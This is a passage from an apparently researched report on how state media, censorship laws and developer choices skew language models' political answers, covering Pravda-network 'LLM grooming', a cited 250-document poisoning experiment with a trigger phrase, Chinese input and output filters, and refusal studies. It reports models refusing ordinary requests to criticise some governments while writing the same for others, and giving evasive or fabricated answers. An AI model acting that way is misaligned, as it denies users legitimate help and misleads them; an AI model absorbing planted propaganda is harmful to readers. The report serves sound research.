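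This is still a correlation, and only ten of the 37 countries fall into the index's two worst categories. Several of those, such as Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, have languages with little online text. Models may write vaguer answers in such languages, and a vague answer about a repressive government can easily look favourable. Asking about the United States doesn't fully remove this worry, because models know far more about American politics.

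Language is also an imprecise proxy for a country's press in some cases. The study uses Hindi to represent India and Afrikaans to represent South Africa, though important newspapers in both countries publish in English. The 70 percent rule excludes Arabic and Russian, so the study doesn't show whether the pattern holds for either.

In a smaller test of 41 vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence models in a similar way, especially where one country has most of a language's speakers. Any institution that publishes a lot of free, uniform text might have this effect, including those most people would want a model to learn from.

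### Results for newer models

The *Nature* paper tested commercial models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026) that the paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then the companies had retired essentially all of those models. Waight and colleagues therefore reran the commercial tests on models from 2026 and put the results on a website.

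*Model Audit*'s page about Chinese and English reports tests of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

The international pattern also held. *Cross-National Audit* compares each country's press freedom score with the share of judgements in which the answer in the country's language was more favourable than the English answer. Across 38 countries (the original 37 plus China), the correlation was −0.89, so a straight line through the press freedom scores would account for about 79 percent (0.89 squared) of the variation in that share between countries.

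That relationship is very strong, but it describes averages over many questions, and averaging removes most of the noise in single answers. Its strength also reflects how consistently the gap follows press freedom, not how large the gap is.

The researchers also changed how they treat refusals. In the paper, they sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, and these usually lost. In the rerun, they dropped every question that a model refused in either language, so the old and new percentages are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the international questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent, so DeepSeek's result is based on the questions it answered.

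Newer models complete phrases from state media far more often than older models did, and still at least as often as phrases from ordinary web text. But *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models, unlike the older ones, were instructed to continue the text without comment, and had room for longer replies. These changes may explain part of the increase, but larger models do tend to memorise more, so some of it is probably real.

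DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English only 59 percent of the time, which looks like a smaller bias than that of the American models in the original paper. The figure is low because its English answers are already very favourable. In English it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan, and the legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

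To compare the models themselves, *Cross-Model Audit* uses a *Bradley-Terry model*, a method for turning the results of many paired contests into one ranking. Each combination of model and language gets a strength, and the probability that A's answer is more favourable than B's is

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the two strengths. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Against an average opponent, it would therefore give the more favourable answer about 40 times out of 41, or 98 percent of the time. One of the two judges was an older DeepSeek model, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation. The *Nature* paper had already found DeepSeek R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of its questions.

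The gap between a model's answers in two languages is a poor measure of how much a state has influenced it. A developer could close the gap by secretly translating every question into English, as Waight and colleagues point out, but the official text would still be in the training data.

### Other explanations for the gap

**A warmer tone in Chinese** could produce some of the gap without any government involvement. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models rated democratic leaders higher in Mandarin too. In the human test by Waight and colleagues, results for other countries were even overall, but raters mostly preferred the Chinese answer on some questions and the English answer on others. With model judges, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. A generally warmer tone should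 have made answers about all four countries more favourable.

Chinese authors might simply think better of China, Russia and North Korea than English-speaking authors do. The Llama experiment gives this some support, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable. But people in China write under censorship, so their posts are not independent of the state either. There is good evidence that the conditions under which people write Chinese text influence models, but weaker evidence on how much of that influence comes from government articles, suppressed criticism or sincere opinion.

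**Developers' own choices** could also matter. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test in which the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, asked ten models for material criticising governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with strict speech laws and 14 percent of requests about five freer ones. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none, so refusal depends heavily on the developer.

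Such caution could make a model judge repressive governments less harshly even if it had not been trained on their newspapers. However, it should have this effect in English as well, so it would not explain the difference between languages that Waight and colleagues measured. They also found the same pattern in their rerun, which left out refusals.

Post-training could still make a model's English and Chinese answers differ if it works better in English. Bladon and Bent found that post-training made three Western models less favorable to China. If companies do most of this training in English, it may make the English answers more critical and leave the Chinese ones closer to the pretraining text. The weaker effect after Chinese post-training in the Llama experiment is consistent with this. Comparing answers in both languages before and after post-training would show how much of the difference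 it explains.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, developer choices are probably the main cause. American models can draw on much the same Chinese web pages but don't praise "whole-process people's democracy" in English, and Chinese law restricts what DeepSeek's models may generate. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), two reports in February 2026 found that Chinese models spread narratives friendly to Beijing, whereas earlier complaints were mostly about refusals.

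**Biased judges** are the least convincing alternative explanation. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models, which isn't ideal, but nine humans found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. Using human labels to correct for the model judges' errors changed the estimates very little, and the rerun used a panel of six judges for most models. Translation may not have fully hidden which answers came from the Chinese prompt, though, because all nine raters knew Chinese politics and could have recognised official slogans in English.

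### Text planted for models to find

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that China's government wrote its news to influence language models, and many of the scripted articles predate ChatGPT. Other campaigns do seem to target models. The best known is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. People now call this tactic *LLM grooming*.

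The claim that Russia's Pravda network can manipulate chatbots by flooding their training data comes mainly from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33 percent of their answers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

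A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found much less support for the network's false claims. On April 22, 2025, researchers put 13 English prompts based on those claims to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which could still mislead a reader.

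The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that repeated a false claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. If these criticisms are right, NewsGuard's figure of 33 percent is far too high an estimate of what ordinary users would read.

All 34 citations came from NewsGuard's own prompts or from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, for instance about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers conclude that the cause is *data voids*, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information, and not successful grooming. But both explanations could be true. A campaign that wants to reach chatbots would do well to publish stories nobody else covers, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. The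 tactic rarely worked on the prompts the researchers tested, but 13 prompts are too few to tell us much about others.

False stories can also reach chatbots without anyone targeting the chatbots. Lawfare cites Storm-1516, a Russian operation whose stories spread through so many websites that they eventually turn up in search results. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Pravda has also gained some respectable-looking links, with its domains appearing among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that users of X add to posts.

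These findings mostly concern web search, where a developer can block a site as soon as somebody identifies it. Removing a site's content from a model's parameters is much harder. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for propaganda in Common Crawl. The study, by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council, found that the archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

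DFRLab then tested whether such pages end up in a model. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, in the version without post-training, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model wrote the rest:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian state outlet RT on alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
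| Reliable Russian News, a site of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Empty pages | No |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, which Glassbridge sites also carry | Readable pages | Yes, almost word for word |

Common Crawl didn't capture the text of the Glassbridge articles because that text appears only after a browser runs the page's JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't do. The Doppelgänger result is more encouraging because it suggests that Meta's filtering removed thousands of pages the crawler could read, or at least that the model didn't memorise them. Llama's completion of the RT article shows that the article was in its training text, but not how Llama would answer a question about the laboratories.

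Pravda's own pages are missing from the table because most were published after the model's training text ends, in December 2023. DFRLab still predicts that they will "almost certainly skew" future answers. It cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a different task from changing what a model writes about Ukraine when the training text also contains many accurate reports.

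Forty thousand pages would also make up only 0.002 percent of a single monthly release of Common Crawl, which has about 2 billion pages, whereas state-coordinated text made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. English fits that last description worse than any other language. Pravda's editions in smaller languages may be more likely to show an effect, once researchers can test a large model that has had no post-training and whose training text extends past 2024.

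## Content laws and refusals to answer

Besides influencing models through the news in their training text, governments can tell developers what a model may not write. China has done this since 2023, and Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics far more often than American ones do. Several American models also decline to criticise governments that punish criticism at home, even when the request comes from another country.

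### China's rules

The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). A true statement can harm the nation's image, so an accurate model can still break the rules.

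Article 17 requires companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before publicly releasing services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In 2024, 238 services completed this filing. Companies must also use lawful training data and prevent illegal content by screening answers and retraining their models. Under Article 21, violations carry penalties from existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data security.

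In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued a technical standard that turned these broad duties into requirements a company can test. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 standard requires a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. Because a model can fail by refusing too much, developers have a reason to teach it acceptable answers.

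The government leaves most enforcement to companies and then checks on them. According to Pan and Xu, the CAC ran a campaign against the abuse of AI from April to July 2025 and published some results. BaiChuan, a model developer, stopped using questionable data sources, and companies such as 360 improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Regulators have also reportedly shut down two websites for offering generative AI without meeting legal requirements.

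### Questions about Chinese politics

To see how models behave under these rules, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The five American models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that the government had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that it had blocked individually. The researchers asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, but couldn't get that many from Ernie Bot.

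When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. A response counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human judgement more than 90 percent of the time, and the gap between the Chinese and American models is too large for the remaining errors to explain. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers also tended to be shorter.

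The accuracy results are less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to identify her as a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek's rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 22 percent, BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's about 8 percent, and the GPT models' between 6 and 10 percent. BaiChuan's rate is similar to the GPT models' rates, but it refused most of the questions. If the 8 percent is a share of all its responses, about a fifth of the answers it attempted were completely inaccurate.

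The inaccurate answers took three forms. In *refutation*, the model disputes the question. When asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, a Chinese model answered that no official information in China identified him as one. In *avoidance*, the model leaves out the main point. One answer about internet censorship said the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. In *fabrication*, the model invents information. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

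Fabrication is the weakest evidence of censorship, because models often invent details when they have little information about a person. Avoidance is probably the hardest for a user to notice.

Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models refused more often because they were less capable, or because they were built for customers with different tastes. To test this, they looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations, historical events and top leaders. They confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each subject. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often, and the gap with the American models shrank, whereas a general weakness should have affected all the questions.

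This control doesn't fully rule out missing training text as an explanation. If Baidu returns pages about a subject, Chinese developers can probably train on such pages too, so the 30 questions differ from the others in two ways at once. The comparison between languages helps a little. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as expected if censored Chinese text played a part, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger.

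The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused the least and wrote the longest answers of the four Chinese models. This may be another sign that regulation increases refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model. Its academic origins may also explain its openness, and China had laws on online content long before 2023. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. Comparing versions of BaiChuan from before and after the 2025 campaign would be a better test, because the developer would stay the same.

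Censorship can also affect questions that have nothing to do with politics. DeepSeek refused to give the researchers travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect it refused because a nearby rock inscription praises Mao Zedong.

### Refusing and taking a side

In Pan and Xu's study of refusals, a model's origin mattered more than the prompt language. Lim and Röttger, who studied the stance of essays and other texts, found that language mattered slightly more. The results are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. A developer can decide that its model should not discuss a protest leader and apply that decision in every language. The stance of an essay depends more on the text the model learned from, and Chinese and English texts about China differ a lot.

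The two studies also used different requests. Pan and Xu asked about dissidents and protests, subjects that Chinese censors suppress completely. Lim and Röttger took their issues from the news, and DeepSeek-V3 refused less than 4 percent of the Chinese-language requests about China, so refusals could have had little effect on the result.

A model that rarely refuses questions may still be restricted in how it answers them. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports tests in which the evaluation company Vals AI put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and instead often endorsed official positions. This is consistent with developers adapting to a standard that penalises both forbidden answers and unnecessary refusals, but the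 tests can't show that this was the reason.

Recent Chinese models don't always follow the official line either. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations, among others. Like Waight and colleagues, Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, but the differences were much larger for the Chinese models.

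The models may be using the language as a clue to what kind of answer the user expects. Ozerov tested this by adding a system prompt that told the model it worked for a company in a particular country. Chinese models generally gave answers less favourable to China when told they worked for a company in the United States. The trained model was the same with each prompt, so how far it repeats the official line depends at least partly on where it appears to be working.

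### Filters and trained refusals

A Chinese chatbot may fail to answer because of its training or because separate software blocked the exchange. Pan and Xu used the companies' programming interfaces, so their refusal rates may include both kinds of failure. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two causes by recording the data that passed between each company's server and the user's browser and comparing it with what appeared on the screen.

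In March 2025, researchers tested the websites of five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and Doubao, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. When asked in English who leads China, Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping. The server sent this answer to the browser, but a filter removed it, and the user saw only a warning that the output might contain "inappropriate content".

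All five services had an input filter, which checked the question before it reached the model, and an output filter, which checked the answer as the model wrote it. The output filter is why some users see a few sentences appear and then vanish. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi could also block an exchange during or after the web search, depending on the service.

The table shows the share of the 80 questions that each service blocked at least once:

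| Service | English (%) | Simplified Chinese (%) | Traditional Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74 | 76 | 83 |
| Kimi | 46 | 49 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| Qwen | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Doubao | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Refusals differ far more between services than between languages, which fits the idea that they mostly reflect company decisions. This also suggests that Chinese law leaves companies a lot of room in how they comply. Doubao's low figures don't prove that it is more open, because a model that has learned to give acceptable answers needs less filtering.

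The input filters of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions every time, including one about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 when asked in either form of Chinese. Output filters were much less consistent. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it blocked all five answers in only 29 of them. The input filter checks the same question each time, but the model writes a new answer, which may or may not contain a forbidden phrase. A researcher who asks a question only once can easily miss an output filter.

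Trained refusals seemed rarer than filter blocks. Ablove and colleagues list 57 trained refusals in about 6,000 attempts, while the filters of Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek alone blocked 1,118 exchanges. This comparison understates the effect of training, because a filter can block a question before the model has a chance to refuse it. Training can also change an answer without producing a refusal. When Qwen was asked five times in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed, it replied once that he had not been dismissed and that the change was a "normal cadre rotation". The other four answers mentioned his dismissal and a reported affair.

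The researchers conclude that companies add filters because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy the Chinese authorities. The filters also affected people outside China, as input filters blocked questions just as consistently in a smaller test from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan as in the main test. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot could also end a conversation and erase it from the user's history.

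A downloaded Chinese model runs without the company's filters but keeps the behavior it learned in training. According to Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, tests have found differences between Kimi's online and downloadable versions. But even a downloadable model may not answer candidly. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a downloadable DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs.

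Trained behavior may also survive when another developer adapts the model. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites a report on a Ugandan chatbot, built from Alibaba's Qwen-3, that repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. But it doesn't always survive. Albergotti reports that a model distilled from the DeepSeek model (trained on its outputs) answered that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

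### The US government's measurements

In September 2025, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. Most of V3.1's answers did not repeat the narratives in either language.

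In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking from a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. On average, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

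Kimi's results differ from those of Ablove and colleagues, who found that the Kimi website blocked nearly as many questions in English as in Chinese. The studies tested different versions, but the contrast may also reflect how refusals work, since a filter can detect a forbidden topic in any language, while agreement with official talking points seems to depend heavily on the language.

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and its results served a political purpose. When it released the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's test counts only Chinese narratives, so it can't show whether American models repeat misleading claims from the US government. This doesn't make the results false, and they are broadly consistent with those of Pan and Xu, who are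 academics. But CAISI's choice of narratives deserves more scrutiny than a neutral body's would.

Some of the European evidence comes from interested parties too. CEPA, an American think tank, quotes Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that DeepSeek "conceals key information" on questions about Estonian security. The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 percent of the time. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

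CAISI's more recent reports give no censorship scores. These include its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it described as the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards against misuse. CAISI's published censorship scores therefore concern models from 2025.

### American rules on ideological neutrality

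The US government has also begun to set political conditions for models, but only for those it buys. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains that the conditions come from an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* means a model should answer factual questions truthfully. *Ideological neutrality* means it should be a nonpartisan tool and its developer should not build partisan judgements into it.

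The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to require compliance in their contracts. Agencies must also give employees a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

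In practice, the memo mostly requires vendors to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified their models. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, it doesn't ban any particular model. The memo exempts national security systems run by the Department of Defense and models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences.

Agencies spent 2026 putting the rules into effect. The Department of Energy issued instructions to its contracting officers in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, drafted a contract clause, and companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the unbiased AI principles among their complaints. The GSA released the clause on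 October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking, and it took effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The Pentagon issued its own guidance later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Another proposal would apply beyond government purchases. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, asked for comments on a draft policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) objects that all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical.

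The American rules are much weaker than the Chinese ones. A Chinese company needs approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public and can lose its service if it breaks the rules. An American company risks losing federal business but can still sell a model that criticises the president. The purchasing rules could also affect other users, because a company may prefer to adjust one model for everyone rather than maintain a separate one for the government. It is too early to tell whether this has happened.

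### Requests to criticise governments

Laws in one country might also affect what a model writes for people in another. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this in March 2026 with ten models from six companies. The board compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It sent every request in English from Australia.

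The requests for critical material either mentioned a protest in the country and asked for a flyer criticising a leader or institution, or asked for a satirical limerick. As noted earlier, the models refused 34 percent of these requests for the restrictive places and 14 percent for the freer ones. After accounting for differences between models, places and targets, the board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 2.8 to 27, partly because the study covers only ten places.

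The average hides big differences between models. These are the figures for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refusals for freer places (%) | Refusals for restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

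A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse to criticise a restrictive government. Meta's Llama refused as often as DeepSeek R1, and Claude refused more often than either DeepSeek model. Pan and Xu found a sharp divide between American and Chinese models, but they asked for information. A model may explain who a dissident is and still decline to write a protest flyer.

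The models did not apply consistent rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, in one case explaining that it could not criticise "Xi Jinping or any other political leader" for use in a protest. But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would get a false idea of how the model treats other leaders.

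The board also asked for opinions, such as whether a government deserved support. Overall, the models refused these requests 41 percent of the time for both groups of places. The DeepSeek models almost never refused, so counting refusals alone would not have shown how often their answers favoured the Chinese authorities. V3.2's answers did so all 60 times and R1's did so 84 percent of the time.

Overall, the models were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, but this advice did not always indicate approval of the government. A model might advise someone not to protest in Saudi Arabia because the police could arrest them. The models' reasoning mentioned risk in 57 percent of the answers that advised against protesting in the restrictive places, compared with 12 percent for the freer places.

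### Possible causes

The board writes that it cannot determine why the refusals differ, but its test design rules out some explanations. It turned off the cloud providers' optional safety filters, so those did not cause the refusals. It used only English and sent every request from the same country, so the prompt language and the user's apparent location cannot explain the gap.

Knowledge of local laws might have made the models cautious. When asked for a flyer about the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce content that violates lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. The reason it gave may not be the real one, and refusals don't follow the laws closely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer requested about Turkey's president, although Turkey was among the restrictive places. Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate.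 Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 percent of requests about Taiwan and 47.5 percent of those about the other freer places. For Taiwan, at least, the models seem to have reacted to a sensitive subject rather than a local ban.

(One of the board's tables shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25 percent of requests about Taiwan, although the report elsewhere puts its refusals at zero. The table's labels for the Google and DeepSeek models appear to be in the wrong order. Reordering them makes the figures match the rest of the report, and the 25 percent then belongs to DeepSeek V3.2.)

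**Concern for the user's safety** is another plausible cause. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was there and might go to prison. Several refusals mentioned such dangers. The board worries that models might not help people in Brisbane protest against the Chinese government, but its flyer request did not describe that situation. The limerick request did not mention a protest, and models generally refused it less often.

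Training text could also contribute, because many documents describe criticism of certain rulers as illegal or dangerous. However, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro presumably learned from much of the same text, yet one refused nothing and the other refused 30 percent of requests about restrictive places. This suggests that post-training matters more, at least for Google's models. The board thinks that training text may explain some of the weaker differences and that post-training probably explains the more consistent ones.

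Company policy might have shaped that post-training. Developers could be worried about legal liability or responding to government pressure, but the study contains no direct evidence of either. Osmonbekov asked four of the companies for comment. Meta declined, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

A follow-up could separate concern for the user from the other causes of refusal by requesting the same flyer criticizing the Thai king for a march in Bangkok and for one in Brisbane. If a model refused only the Bangkok request, the reason would probably be the danger of protesting in Thailand. If it refused both, it would be restricting criticism of the king even where that criticism is legal.

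## Effects on users and their decisions

A skewed answer can do harm only if someone relies on one model in one language, misses the different answer that another model or language would have given, is persuaded, and then acts. Researchers have good evidence that people use chatbots for news, and some evidence that a slanted chatbot can change their opinions. Much less is known about how often people compare answers. The evidence is weakest on whether changed opinions lead to decisions outside experiments.

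### How many people rely on chatbots

In 2026, 10 percent of people surveyed used an AI chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Use ranged from 17 percent in the youngest age group to 5 percent in the oldest. Only 1 percent of people called AI their main source of news. The figures come from an annual survey in which YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026).

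Among people who use chatbots, 44 percent trust news from them, compared with 17 percent of people who don't use them. Using a chatbot may build trust, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to use them.

Growth was fastest in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, while most research on slanted answers concerns the United States and China. In Turkey and Hong Kong, where press freedom is limited, asking a chatbot whether a news source is reliable was one of the more common uses. Across 37 countries, including Turkey, Waight and colleagues found that models favour a government more in its own language when its press is less free. A Turkish reader who asks a chatbot for an outside opinion on the local press may therefore get an answer influenced by that press.

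The survey covered only news. Political questions seem to be a small share of what people ask, judging by the Chinese ChatGPT conversations that Waight and colleagues studied. Investors may rely on AI more. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which over 40 percent of institutional investors used AI tools for market analysis, although this includes many uses besides asking a chatbot for a forecast.

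### Seeing only one answer

A search engine shows a page of competing results, but a chatbot usually gives one answer. Users can check that answer by opening the sources the chatbot links to. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4 percent of people said they always or often open source links from chatbots, compared with 19 percent for search engines and 17 percent for social media.

That comparison makes chatbot users look more careless than they are, because the percentages include people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9 percent of people in those markets use them for news, so a little under half of those users say they regularly open the sources. People may exaggerate how often they check. Checking the sources can show that a sentence in the answer is wrong, but it won't reveal a regulator's letter that none of them mentions.

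A third of chatbot news users said they used chatbots partly to translate news into their preferred language. These readers may be the least able to check the original. The survey chapter gives no figure for how many people ask a second chatbot the same question, or ask the same chatbot again in another language. Probably few do, but this is an assumption.

### Answers that change the subject to China

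Some skewed answers are easy to notice. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that when Kimi K2.5 was asked how Australia views the international order, its answer began with Australia and then moved to China's commitment to peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China".

CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, tested whether China's content rules affect answers about other countries. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The topics ranged from cuisine and geography to elections, ethnic minorities and the war in Ukraine. Claude scored each answer from 0, for no unnecessary mention of China, to 3, for an answer that barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

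Leaving out Taiwan, the English test produced 5,760 answers. Of these, 551 scored 2 or 3, which is just under 10 percent, and about two-thirds of the 551 were complete diversions. Questions about food, history and most economic subjects got normal answers. The failures depended on the topic much more than on whether a country was friendly to China. The table shows how often each model scored 2 or 3 on the ten worst topics:

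| Model | English (%) | Mandarin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14 | about 14 |

Of the English answers about Taiwan itself, 81 percent scored 2 or 3. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the statement that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

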